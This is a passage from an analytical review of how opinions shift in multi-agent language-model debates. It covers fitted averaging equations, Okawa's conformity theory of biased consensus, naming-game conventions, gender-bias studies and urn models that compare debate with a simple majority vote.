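| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.49 | 56 | 44 | <1 | 60 |

The default view has the largest share in every row, but its lead varies a lot. Llama 3.1 agents barely responded to their neighbours on any topic, whereas for Gemma 3 on gun control the two influences were about equal (λ_neigh = 0.165, λ_b = 0.172). Probine and colleagues summarise the balance differently, by dividing λ_neigh by λ_b × b. In the Gemma 3 case this ratio is 2.39, which overstates the neighbours' influence. It is high only because b is fairly close to neutral, and a moderate default view can influence agents as strongly as an extreme one.

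The weight on the first opinion never exceeded 0.04, and adding that term to DeGroot's equation hardly changed the error. Adding homophily reduced the error by up to 15% in equations without a default view, but changed it by about 2% or less in equations with one. Homophily probably seemed useful because the first group of equations left out the default view.

Probine and colleagues also fitted an equation without neighbours, in which each agent's opinion depends only on its own earlier opinions and the default view. Its error in predicting the average opinion was at most about 4% higher than with neighbours included, and sometimes lower. The average is a weak test of social influence, since agents who influence one another equally can converge without changing it. But the error in the spread of opinions was no larger without neighbours either, so in these discussions, what the other agents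 wrote did little to help predict an agent's future opinion.

The default-view term left the error in the spread of opinions about the same or slightly worse, so it helps to predict a group's average opinion more than how much its members differ. In a larger network of 60 Llama 3.1 agents discussing vaccines, the term again reduced the error in the average by 88%.

All nine values of b in the table are positive, meaning that the agents drifted towards agreement with the proposition they were discussing. The models may favour all those propositions, but a model that tends to agree with any statement would produce the same pattern. The model in Berjawi and colleagues' experiment might also produce it, as its agents moved towards both stronger climate policy and stricter immigration policy. Distinguishing the two explanations requires also running discussions with the propositions negated.

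### Pairs of agents and negated statements

Brockers and colleagues separated the influence of other agents from the default view using conversations between two agents. They used 12 statements, each with a negated version. Some have a clear scientific answer (the earth is flat), some are controversial (abortions should be legal), and others are philosophical questions or matters of taste (Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky). Each agent started with one of five opinions, from −2 to 2, and the pair exchanged arguments five times. The researchers ran 25 conversations for each combination of starting opinions on each of six models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mixtral, DolphinMixtral (a version of Mixtral with less safety training), GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast.

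After each exchange, the researchers asked both agents how far they agreed with the statement on a five-point scale. They measured agreement as the average of the five options, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, rather than taking a single answer. They then removed the question from each agent's memory so it could not affect the rest of the conversation.

Their equation predicts how much agent i changes its opinion x_i in exchange t (counting from 0) as the sum of four terms:

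- Interaction: α e^(−t/τ₁) (x_j − x_i), a pull towards the current opinion x_j of the other agent.
- Topic bias: β₁ e^(−t/τ₂) (b − x_i), a pull towards an opinion b that the model favours on this topic. For the negated statement, b changes sign.
- Agreement bias: β₂ e^(−t/τ₃) (2 − x_i), a pull towards strong agreement with the statement, whatever it says.
- Anchoring bias: β₃ e^(−t/τ₄) (a − x_i), a pull towards a, the starting opinion of the agent that spoke first. It applies only to the agent that spoke second.

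The strengths α, β₁, β₂ and β₃ are the fractions of the distance to its target that each pull would move an agent at the start of the conversation. The agreement and anchoring strengths can be negative, which pushes the agent away from the target. Each effect fades by a factor of e^(−t/τ), so after τ exchanges it has 37% of its original strength. Brockers and colleagues fit the equation with a range of plausible values for each number and allow for random variation around the prediction.

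Negating the statement under debate separates topic bias from agreement bias because it reverses the direction of topic bias but not of agreement bias. Comparing true and false wordings in Chuang and colleagues' results similarly separated GPT-3.5's pull towards the truth from its reluctance to agree. DolphinMixtral agents arguing about Bach and Stravinsky moved towards agreeing with the statement both when it favoured Bach and when it denied that Bach was greater, so a musical preference cannot explain both shifts.

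Topic bias was the best single predictor of opinion change in all six models, and interaction was the second best in most. For most models, the estimated b was close to the scientific consensus on topics that have one, and usually closer to neutral on matters of taste. For example, b was above 1.8 for Llama, Qwen, Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini on whether climate change is an important issue.

Agreement bias differed much more between models. It was about as strong as topic bias and interaction in Llama, moderate in both versions of Mixtral, and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok. It was negative in Qwen, meaning the model tended not to agree, as with GPT-3.5. A debate about a badly worded proposition could therefore drift in opposite directions on two models with the same topic bias.

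Anchoring was negative in every model except DolphinMixtral. Taken literally, this means that the second agent moves away from the first speaker's starting opinion. But at the start of the conversation, that opinion is also the first speaker's current opinion, so the anchoring and interaction terms have the same target for the second agent. The negative value may therefore mean only that the second agent responds less to the first exchange than its partner does. Anchoring by itself also predicted very little of the change.

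### Influences that fade

The weights in Probine and colleagues' equation are constant, so the agents keep moving until the pulls on them balance. In the conversations that Brockers and colleagues ran, most of the movement came in the first exchange or two. The estimated τ for topic bias was about half an exchange in Llama, one in Qwen and just over two in Mixtral. The exception was DolphinMixtral, whose topic and agreement biases lasted through the whole conversation.

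If the pull toward the default view fades, an agent can get stuck between its first opinion and the default view. Suppose an agent starts at −1, the default view is 1, and the pull initially closes half the distance. If the pull stays constant, the agent reaches 0.94 after five exchanges. If it fades with τ = 1, the agent reaches only 0.26 and then almost stops. The agent moves equally far in the first exchange in both cases, so one round isn't enough to tell whether the pull is fading. When the pull fades quickly, adding rounds does little to remove the bias left after the first few. Bias can therefore become entrenched even if agents don't become stubborn about their original opinions.

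Unlike the other models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the most capable in the comparison, tended to show a larger estimated effect of interaction than of topic bias, although topic bias still explained more by itself. Their agents' opinions changed least overall, and pairs of Grok agents ended about as far apart as they began, so the larger interaction effect does not mean these agents were especially open to persuasion. It was relatively large partly because the biases were weak. Greater capability may not be the reason for the difference, since these models also differ from the others in their makers and training.

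An agent's uncertainty also affected how predictably its opinion changed. An average answer of 0 can come from a model that is confidently neutral or from one that divides its probability between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Brockers and colleagues found that agents with more divided answers tended to change their opinions less predictably in the next exchange, so two agents with the same average rating can behave quite differently once a debate starts. The correlation was strong in Qwen (0.95) and weak in Llama (0.38).

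### What a default-view term may absorb

The term λ_b b captures any steady movement in one direction that the other terms miss. Probine and colleagues accept that this movement may come partly from the prompts, the language typical of a topic and how they measured opinions, and they do not separate these effects from the model's own view. Taubenfeld and colleagues' retraining experiment is better evidence that the model's view is a cause, because they changed that view directly.

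Measurement errors could contribute a good deal to an estimated default view. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, stored each agent's opinion outside the language model as a number from 0 to 1 and updated it with a fixed formula. The language model only put the number into words, and a model then converted the words back into a number for the listeners. The topic was an invented policy question on which no model should have had a strong view. Twenty agents who readily believed what they heard started with an average opinion of 0.50. With GPT-5.4 they converged on 0.50, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 they converged on 0.15 and with Llama 4 Scout on 0.01, because small errors in expressing and reading opinions had accumulated over the rounds. Fitting a default-view equation to the Llama 4 Scout discussions would therefore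 produce an extreme default view that the model may not have.

The agents never see Probine and colleagues' scores, so the scores do not feed back into the discussion in this way, but they can still distort the estimates. Until an agent posts, it gets the score of its persona prompt. If its first post scores differently only because it is written in a different style, the equation counts the difference as a change of opinion. The researchers compared the scores with their own ratings of 100 Llama posts about climate change and found a moderate correlation. The scores were accurate for posts that strongly accepted human-caused warming but noisier for sceptical posts, where drift towards the consensus would show.

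Brockers and colleagues ask the agents for their opinions directly instead of scoring their text, yet b, the fitted term for the default view, does not always match the opinion a model states. Llama without a persona mildly agreed that humans have free will, with an average answer of 0.86, but the b estimated from its debates was −1.99, close to the strongest possible disagreement. The two measures are correlated across topics, so b usually reflects the default view, but anyone studying a particular topic should also ask the model.

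Some agents also failed to adopt their assigned opinion. Brockers and colleagues have the model write a short monologue expressing the opinion, which serves as the agent's persona. In one case, Llama was supposed to write a monologue strongly opposing vaccination but defended it instead. The resulting agent scored 1.99 before the conversation began. In a study that recorded only assigned starting opinions, this agent would appear to have completely changed its opinion.

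Another problem is how often the prompt repeats the persona. Probine and colleagues reminded their agents of their assigned opinion before every post and told them it was their stable perspective. The weight on the first opinion was still surprisingly low, and the balance between neighbours and default view might be different without the reminders. A study by He and colleagues found that the weights depend on such choices. When they kept each agent's first message in view, the weight that Qwen 2.5 agents gave to their own current opinion fell from 0.34 to 0.20, while for Llama 3.3 it rose from 0.20 to 0.31. However, they fitted a different equation in each condition, so the prompt may not explain all of the change.

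*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* simulates a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Restating the agents' positions changed support for resuming by seven or eight percentage points, while hearing other agents changed it by two or three. After an ordinary debate, 44% of the agents that chose a side favoured resuming with one model and 45% with another. The figures were 46% and 48% when the agents spoke without hearing one another, and 51% and 53% when they debated with their positions restated.

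The form of the equation may also be wrong. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured directly how eight small open models revise an opinion. Each model saw a conversation in which it had already estimated how likely a claim was to be true, then read another agent's estimate and gave a new one. In a control condition, it gave a new estimate without reading another agent's. A weighted average of the two estimates must lie between them, but 41% of Llama 3.1's revisions fell outside that range. Excluding those that the model's drift in the control condition could explain reduced the figure to 4%. Most of the failure of simple averaging thus comes from drift, which a default-view term is meant to capture.

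Adding a default view does not explain all of the failure, however. When two agents' estimates were well apart, between 5% and 24% of revisions, depending on the model, moved away from the other agent's estimate. A default view can account for such a move if it lies in the direction of the move, but an agent that truly reacts against its peers would need a negative weight on their estimates, which none of these averaging equations allow. The influence of a message also depended on its wording, so a single number for the influence of other agents applies only to the style of debate in which it was measured. In simulations based on the measurements for a small Qwen model, groups ended with an average belief of 0.30 when messages were assertive and 0.61 when they were hedged.

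No single equation suits every model. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found that the Friedkin–Johnsen equation fitted best for three of their six. All of the averaging equations also assume that a group's influence grows in proportion to its size. If an agent gives its nine neighbours equal weight, six who favour an option have twice as much influence on it as three who oppose it. An agent that adopts the majority's answer would instead move fully to the option the six favour.

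## When conformity turns a small lean into a biased consensus

Suppose an agent hears from nine others, six of whom favour one option. If it chooses that option 67% of the time, matching the share it hears, the group's split will stay the same on average. If it follows the majority more closely and chooses the option 79% of the time, the majority will probably grow in the next round, and agents will then be even more likely to choose that option. Okawa's theory of biased consensus is based on this feedback.

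### A model of magnets

Physicists use the Ising model to explain why iron becomes magnetic. Each atom acts as a tiny magnet that points up or down. It tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat flips it at random. In hot iron, about as many atoms point up as down. Below a critical temperature, the pull between neighbours is stronger than the effect of heat, and most atoms end up pointing the same way, even if almost nothing favoured that direction at first. Social scientists have long applied the same mathematics to people choosing between two options, and Okawa applies it to debating agents.

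Each agent chooses 1 or −1. The push on it towards option 1 is

F = λ × (sum of the choices it hears) + h ± γ/2.

Here λ is the agent's conformity, h is the pull of the task (such as towards a correct answer) and γ is the strength of the bias. The sign is plus if the bias favours option 1 and minus if it favours the other. The bias appears as γ/2 because raising one option's score by γ has the same effect as raising it by γ/2 and lowering the other's by γ/2. If an agent hears z̄ others on average and the group's average lean is m(t), the sum of the choices it hears is about z̄ m(t).

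The agent picks option 1 with probability proportional to exp(F/T) and option −1 with probability proportional to exp(−F/T). This is how a language model picks words, and Okawa takes the noise T to be the sampling temperature. The agent's average choice is then

[exp(F/T) − exp(−F/T)] / [exp(F/T) + exp(−F/T)] = tanh(F/T).

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is S-shaped. It nearly equals its input when the input is small, and it flattens out towards −1 and 1 when the input is large. For the whole group this gives

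m(t+1) = tanh[(λ z̄ m(t) + h ± γ/2) / T].

### Where feedback takes over

Two quantities determine what happens. One is the feedback strength, K = λ z̄/T. The other is the constant lean, c = (h ± γ/2)/T, which acts on the agents in every round whatever the others choose. While m is small, tanh hardly bends, so

m(t+1) ≈ K m(t) + c.

Each round multiplies the existing lean by K and adds c. If K is below 1, the contributions of earlier rounds shrink, and the lean levels off at about c/(1 − K). If K is above 1, the lean keeps growing until tanh flattens. In the table, the group starts at 0 with a constant lean c of 0.05.

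| Round | Lean with K = 2 | Lean with K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Eventually | 0.96 | 0.10 |

In round 1, both groups choose the favoured option 52.5% of the time. The group with weak feedback ends at 55%, and the one with strong feedback ends at 98%. In the averaging equations of Probine and colleagues, a default view can pull a group towards that view but not past it, but the kind of conformity Okawa describes can make a group far more one-sided than any of its members would be alone.

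The threshold depends on the design of the debate as well as on the model. At a temperature of 1, if each agent hears ten others, conformity must exceed 0.1 for feedback to turn a small lean into a biased consensus. The threshold rises to 0.2 if each agent hears five.

### Luck in small groups

The equation describes the average outcome in a very large group. In a small group, random variation in the agents' choices does not cancel out. Okawa therefore adds a random term of roughly 1/√z̄, which is about 0.3 when each agent hears ten others and 0.03 when each hears a thousand.

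This term turns the sharp threshold into a gradual change. Below the threshold, a small group still looks somewhat one-sided. Eleven agents that each flip a fair coin have an average lean of 0.25 if the direction is ignored. Okawa ignores the direction in most of the experiments by reporting |m|.

Above the threshold, chance can lead a group to a consensus opposite to its bias. With K = 2 and a constant lean of 0.05, a group can settle at 0.96 or at −0.95. It moves toward −0.95 if its starting lean is below −0.05, which would happen by chance in about 43% of eleven-agent groups but in fewer than one in a thousand groups of a thousand agents. When the bias is slight, conformity in a small group therefore often entrenches a lean that arose by chance. Okawa counts any such agreement as biased consensus, although a group that unanimously picks Jane in one run and John in the next has no systematic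 lean.

A consensus is also hard to leave because the random term, which is proportional to √(1 − m²), shrinks as the lean m grows. At a lean of 0.96, it is 28% as large as in an evenly split group.

### Neutral symbols and two names

Okawa first tested the theory on choices that have no correct answer, so h is 0. In one test, agents chose between two symbols, such as the letters O and I. In the other, they read a short scenario and assigned its first task to Jane or John. The agents saw one another's choices but no reasons, so good arguments cannot explain any agreement. To control the bias, Okawa added a fixed amount to the score the model gave one of the options.

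With a large added bias, the groups converged on the favoured option. With a weak one, they came close to unanimity only at low temperatures. GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 all showed this pattern in both tasks. At low temperatures, Llama groups choosing between Jane and John converged in only a few rounds.

The second task is a better measure of name preference than of stereotyping. If the first task is stereotypically female in some scenarios and male in others, a model that follows stereotypes will favour Jane in some and John in others. These preferences would cancel out in a single estimate of its gender bias.

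Okawa also varied four features of the debate in the symbol task, with 20 runs for each setting. The consensus weakened when each agent saw fewer of the others, which lowers z̄. It also weakened when Okawa raised top-p, which adds noise by letting the model choose from a wider range of words. The equation predicts both effects.

The other two results are hard to interpret. One change showed agents how confident the others were. A figure caption says this lowers conformity, but the main text says it raises it. The other change varied the agents' prompts, from describing an assistant that puts accuracy first to describing one that agrees with everyone. Okawa treats the more sycophantic prompts as raising conformity, which should strengthen the consensus, yet reports that all four changes weakened it. The appendix lists the sycophantic prompts but resolves neither contradiction, so these two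 results do not count for or against the theory.

### Models that seem not to conform

Okawa also used the equation to estimate each model's conformity and bias from how its groups moved from one round to the next. In the name task, Llama and the base version of Qwen had little preference between the names but clearly conformed, and DeepSeek conformed most strongly. λ was negative for the GPT models, so their agents tended to move away from the majority.

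Groups running GPT-4.1 Nano reached a biased consensus at low temperatures, even though negative feedback cannot amplify a small lean. In the equation, the temperature T divides the bias as well as the conformity, so lowering it strengthens the effect of an agent's own bias. An agent with a push of 0.4 towards John and no conformity would choose John 66% of the time at a temperature of 1.2 and 98% of the time at 0.2. A group of such agents would appear to have reached a consensus although none had influenced another. This is probably what happened with the GPT models, if the estimates are right. The estimates may be wrong because a group that is nearly unanimous from the first round changes too little to show how much its members conform.

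Other researchers have found strong conformity in a GPT model. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) uses a rule published by De Marzo, Castellano and García, in which an agent that sees its peers' opinions adopts an option with probability ½[tanh(βm) + 1]. This is Okawa's equation without the constant lean. The feedback strength β was about 7 for GPT-4o and 1.9 for DeepSeek, both above the threshold of 1. The tasks and models differ from Okawa's, but negative conformity is not a general feature of GPT models.

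The two lines of work also disagree about group size. In Okawa's equation, feedback grows in proportion to the number of agents heard, so larger groups should agree more easily. But *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) recounts De Marzo and colleagues' finding that agents agreed on an arbitrary choice only below a certain group size, which depended on the model. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* explains this by saying that agents become worse at noticing a weak majority as the list of opinions gets longer, so β falls and may drop below 1. They still recognise a strong majority in a list of any length. Okawa's formula may therefore apply to debates among three to eleven agents but not to debates among hundreds.

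### Portfolios and verdicts

Okawa then tested two more realistic tasks, each with seven rounds and temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. In the first, ten agents running GPT-4.1 Nano each proposed how to invest $10,000, read the others' portfolios and revised their own. In the second, six agents judged 148 pairs of answers, choosing the better answer in each pair. GPT-3.5 had written one answer and GPT-4 the other. The agents all ran GPT-3.5 in one version of this task and GPT-4 in another.

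At temperatures below 0.5, the agents settled on a biased consensus within one or two rounds of discussion. The investors concentrated on American shares and on technology shares, and the judges favoured answers from their own model. At low temperatures, the investors' portfolios also returned less relative to the world market, and the judges agreed less with people.

The investment returns are weak evidence of good judgement. They cover about five weeks, from 7 December 2025 to 12 January 2026, and Okawa accepts that short-term market movements could affect them. Over such a short period, a portfolio with fewer American shares may do better simply because those shares had a poor month.

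The judges' self-bias scores are hard to interpret because a model may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. At a temperature of 1.5, one set of judges scored 0.895 for self-bias and 0.869 for agreement with people. If both scores are shares of verdicts, at least 76% of the verdicts favoured the judges' own model and matched human opinion, so most of the measured self-bias would be correct judgement.

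### Mixed groups

The theory predicts that varied groups are less prone to biased consensus. When agents differ, the group's next lean is the average of their separate tanh curves, which can be less steep than any one of them. Suppose K is 1.5 for every agent, but half have a constant lean of 1 and the other half a constant lean of −1. When the group is evenly split, each agent is on a flatter part of its curve, where the slope is 0.42 of its maximum. The effective feedback is 1.5 × 0.42, or 0.63, which is below the threshold. This depends on the biases being opposed, because if every agent has a constant lean of 1, the group ends up at 0.99.

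To test the prediction, Okawa formed groups of three agents from GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 at a temperature of 1.2. As the added bias varied, the final lean ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in single-model groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. In the paper's strongest test, Okawa estimated the models' conformity and bias from the single-model groups alone, and the equation then closely predicted the results of the mixed groups.

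The evidence for mixing temperatures is much weaker. Okawa compared groups at a single temperature of 1.5 with groups whose temperatures ranged from 1.4 to 1.6 in the investing task and from 1.3 to 1.7 in the judging task. In both tasks, agents remembered only the previous round.

| Measure | All agents at 1.5 | Mixed temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Investing: bias | 0.918 ± 0.010 | 0.898 ± 0.010 |
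| Investing: return relative to the market | 1.52 ± 0.11 | 1.61 ± 0.12 |
| Judging: bias | 0.895 ± 0.038 | 0.876 ± 0.003 |
| Judging: performance | 0.869 ± 0.010 | 0.878 ± 0.015 |

All four differences favour the mixed groups, but if the margins are standard errors, as in the paper's figures, each difference could easily be due to chance. The theory also doesn't predict an improvement of this size. Near an even split, feedback depends on the average of 1/T, which is 0.669 for temperatures of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 and 0.667 for a uniform 1.5. The mixed group should therefore have very slightly more feedback.

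The number of agents is also unclear. Okawa's main text and appendix both list ten agents for investing and six for judging in the first experiments. For the mixed-temperature experiments, the main text lists six for investing and ten for judging, even though it describes everything except the agents' memory as unchanged. If the mixed and uniform groups differed in size, temperature was not the only difference between them.

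### Biased groups of unbiased agents

In Okawa's equation, an agent's bias is a fixed quantity that one could measure before the debate. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found group preferences that such a measurement would miss.

Twenty-four agents played a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they differed. Each agent remembered its last five games. Its prompt described a game with one partner and didn't mention a wider population or a goal of general agreement. The temperature was 0.5. For the options Q and M, the table compares the first choices of agents with empty memories with the letter that whole groups settled on.

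| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first choices differs significantly from an even split. Claude's result could be due to chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if neither letter had an advantage. Chance cannot explain the Llama results.

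The researchers traced the origin of the preference for M in Llama 3.1. After a match, an agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it switched 97.3% of the time. Neither habit favours a letter, but an asymmetry appeared in the third game among agents that had failed to match twice. Those that had played M and then Q chose M 84.8% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Overall, agents chose M in 56% of third games. From then on, they met M more often, so they matched on it more often and repeated it.

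These agents were biased from the start, but only in how they responded to certain histories. Asking a model for its view before a debate therefore does not rule out bias during the debate. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training showed a similar lean one game earlier, so instruction training is not the only source of the lean.

The preference also affected how easily a group's consensus could be overturned. In groups of 48 Llama 3 agents that had all settled on Q, one agent that always played M was enough to convert the rest. Converting a group that had settled on M took six agents that always played Q.

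Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may be repeating what they learned in training. When they described the game to a range of models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. They also argue that the simulation's rules favour a word that has already produced a match. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the game does not dictate which word should win. The objection weakens the claim that agents spontaneously invented conventions, but it does much less to explain a preference for M, because knowing how to coordinate gives no reason to choose M over Q.

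A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), used eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, and found that groups could reverse the preference of lone agents. Lone Llama 3.1 agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Okawa's equation cannot produce this in a large group that starts evenly split, because positive feedback only enlarges the constant lean. Such a reversal requires a bias that changes with what the agents have experienced.

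Larger groups were also more predictable. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown in detail, rising to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the groups grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. To simulate such large groups, the researchers recorded each model's probabilities for every possible memory and drew choices from those records instead of running the model each time. The pattern fits Okawa's equation, in which early luck may decide the outcome in a small group, while a large one follows the bias.

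### Gender stereotypes and losing moves

In *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, Borah and Mihalcea (2024) studied gender bias in open discussion. They wrote 111 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, in which three or four characters divide up tasks. A typical scenario has equal numbers of women and men, and equal numbers of stereotypically female and stereotypically male tasks. Each agent plays one character, described to it only by name and gender. The agent proposes an assignment of tasks, discusses it with the others for two rounds, and then gives a final assignment. The bias score is the share of stereotypical assignments minus the share that reverse the stereotype.

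In some runs, the researchers privately told every agent to claim the same task for itself. They also had each model assign the tasks alone, without personas or discussion.

| Model | Alone | Discussion: first → last | Discussion with a private goal: first → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.27 → 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.49 → 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.51 → 0.52 | 0.25 → 0.57 |

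Bias rose in all six comparisons, but not every increase shows amplification. Mistral's score rose by less than 0.01 without private goals. The biggest increases came with private goals, which had lowered the first scores by making every agent claim the same task. Discussion may just have undone that effect. (The shares behind GPT-4's first score of 0.49 add up to 117%, so that figure may be wrong.) GPT-4 was also more biased alone than after any discussion, so whether discussion raised or lowered its bias depends on the baseline. Borah and Mihalcea did not run a no-discussion control.

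The researchers reduced the bias considerably by training GPT-3.5 agents on labelled examples and prompting them to check their own assignments for bias. These agents scored 0.01 on new scenarios. GPT-4, which received only the prompt, overcorrected and began to reverse the stereotypes.

Okawa cites this study and *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that interaction amplifies social bias. But Oh and colleagues studied mistakes in strategy games. In one game, Fibonacci Nim, players take objects from a pile and may take at most twice as many as their opponent just did. The best move is known, so a group's favourite move is either right or wrong.

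They estimated how often a model chose each move before and after three rounds of debate. Every move that began with a share above one half became more common, whether or not it was a good move. To explain this, they imagine agents meeting in pairs. If both favour a move, they keep it. If only one does, the move wins with a probability equal to its original share, p(0). Its share then changes as

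p(t+1) = p(t)² + 2p(t)[1 − p(t)] p(0),

which rearranges to

p(t+1) = p(t) × {1 + [1 − p(t)] [2p(0) − 1]}.

The last bracket is positive if the original share is above one half and negative if it is below. Over three rounds, a move that starts at 60% rises to 65%, 69% and then 74%, while one that starts at 40% falls to 26%. Unlike Okawa's equation, this one has no threshold for conformity, so even a slight initial majority grows. The average prediction error was −2.5%, although errors in opposite directions could partly cancel in that average.

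### Does randomness remove the bias?

Raising the temperature lowered the measured bias in Okawa's experiments, but randomness can hide a bias without removing it. The equation helps to distinguish a hidden bias from one that has been removed. In the table, every agent has a push of 0.1 towards the favoured option, and λ z̄ is 1.

| Temperature | Feedback strength | Lean of an agent alone | Final lean of the group |
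|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Raising the temperature cuts the lone agent's lean to a quarter without changing the push behind it. This part of the improvement only hides the bias, which will return if the temperature is lowered again. But the amount that debate adds to the lean also falls, from 0.78 at the lowest temperature to 0.05 at the highest, and this is a real reduction in amplification.

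Comparing only the final bias at different temperatures mixes the two effects. Okawa's round-by-round records are more informative because they show that at low temperatures the bias grows after the first round. Running the same agents without discussion at each temperature would show how much of that growth comes from the other agents.

The judges' better performance at high temperatures could come from added randomness rather than better judgment. Suppose that GPT-3.5 judges unanimously choose GPT-3.5's answers when people mostly prefer GPT-4's. Replacing their verdicts with coin flips would raise their accuracy towards 50% without making them any better at judging. In investing, noise did little to hide the bias, and the bias score was still 0.918 at a temperature of 1.5. If the score is simply the proportion of the portfolio in American shares, that is about 92%. Flint and colleagues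 likewise report that the group preferences in their naming games persist across temperatures.

Randomness can make the final choice better, not just noisier, if it gives agents different starting points. Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o write strategic advice for each agent before a debate, using temperatures from 0 to 1. Higher temperatures produced more varied advice, and the agents found the best move in Fibonacci Nim more often.

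## Why the average belief can stay still while single debates lock in

In the equations of Okawa and of Oh and colleagues, a small lean can grow because agents follow a majority more closely than its size warrants. Choi and colleagues analysed agents that instead weight each answer in proportion to how many times they have seen it, and proved that debate leaves their beliefs, on average, where they started. Any single group can still settle well away from that average and stay there.

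### Beliefs as counts

In this model, an agent holds a count for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. An agent with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a belief of 3/5, or 0.6, in the right answer. The counts are a mathematical stand-in for the model's uncertainty, and no language model literally stores them. Each round has three steps:

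1. Every agent draws an answer at random, with a probability equal to its belief in that answer.
2. Every agent reads the answers of the agents it can hear, including its own.
3. For each answer it reads, the agent adds 1 to the matching count.

Mathematicians call this kind of process Pólya's urn. Someone draws a coloured ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour, so each draw makes that colour a little more likely next time.

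The theorem says that if the average belief of the agents an agent hears equals its own belief, its expected belief in the next round equals its present one. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. The proof is short. Let S be the total of the agent's counts and p its belief in the right answer, so that its count for that answer is pS. If it reads n answers and c of them are right, its new belief is

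(pS + c) / (S + n).

Each agent it hears gives the right answer with a probability equal to that agent's belief, so the expected value of c is the sum of those beliefs. By the condition, they average p, so the sum is np. The expected new belief is therefore

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

The condition holds if all the agents start with identical counts and hear everyone's answers, because they then add the same answers and their counts stay identical.

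The proof applies to any answer, including a wrong one or one that a bias favours, so in this model debate neither strengthens nor weakens a bias on average.

### How early chance carries forward

Suppose five identical agents start with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and all hear one another. On average, three of their five answers are right, which raises the counts to 6 and 4 and leaves the belief in the right answer at 0.6. But the number of right answers varies between groups. If only one is right, the counts become 4 and 6 and the belief falls to 0.4. If all five are right, the counts become 8 and 2 and the belief rises to 0.8. Each of these two outcomes occurs in about 8% of groups.

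The unlucky group does not tend to recover. Its expected belief is now 0.4 in every later round, because the theorem applies again from the new starting point. To get back to 0.6 in the second round, all five agents would have to answer correctly, which has a 0.4⁵, or about 1%, chance of happening.

Later answers also change the belief less. In the first round, one more right answer raises the belief by 1/10, because the counts then add up to 10. In the second round it adds 1/15, and in the fifth only 1/30. If the debate went on forever, the final beliefs of different groups would average 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.17, and the first round would account for about 40% of the variance.

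Early chance matters more when the starting counts are smaller. With counts of 30 and 20 instead of 3 and 2, the first round can move the belief only to between 0.55 and 0.64. With 0.3 and 0.2, it can move the belief to anywhere from 0.05 to 0.96. All three agents start with a belief of 0.6, so their first answers would look the same, but the later beliefs of the agent with the smallest counts depend almost entirely on which answers happen to come up first.

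Real groups often lock in more completely than the urn does. If each agent copied a randomly chosen answer from the previous round, the expected share of right answers would again stay the same, but every group would eventually become unanimous and, after that, never change its answer. A group that started with three right answers out of five would end up unanimously right 60% of the time and unanimously wrong 40% of the time, so the expected share would still be 60%.

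Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) observed a similar pattern in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. They had groups of seven agents judge answers from the JudgeBench test and counted how many agents were right in each round. The counts varied widely at first, but by the second round groups tended to have either seven right or none. Accuracy still hardly changed. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single agent was right 58.0% of the time and the debating group 58.9%.

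### Debate against a simple vote

If debate doesn't raise the average belief, any advantage of a group over one agent has to come from the vote. Choi and colleagues tested this with five agents on seven sets of questions: arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two tests of common sense, and a choice between more and less helpful replies. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
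|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| All hear all, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| All hear all, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Each hears a few, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Each hears a few, 5 rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |
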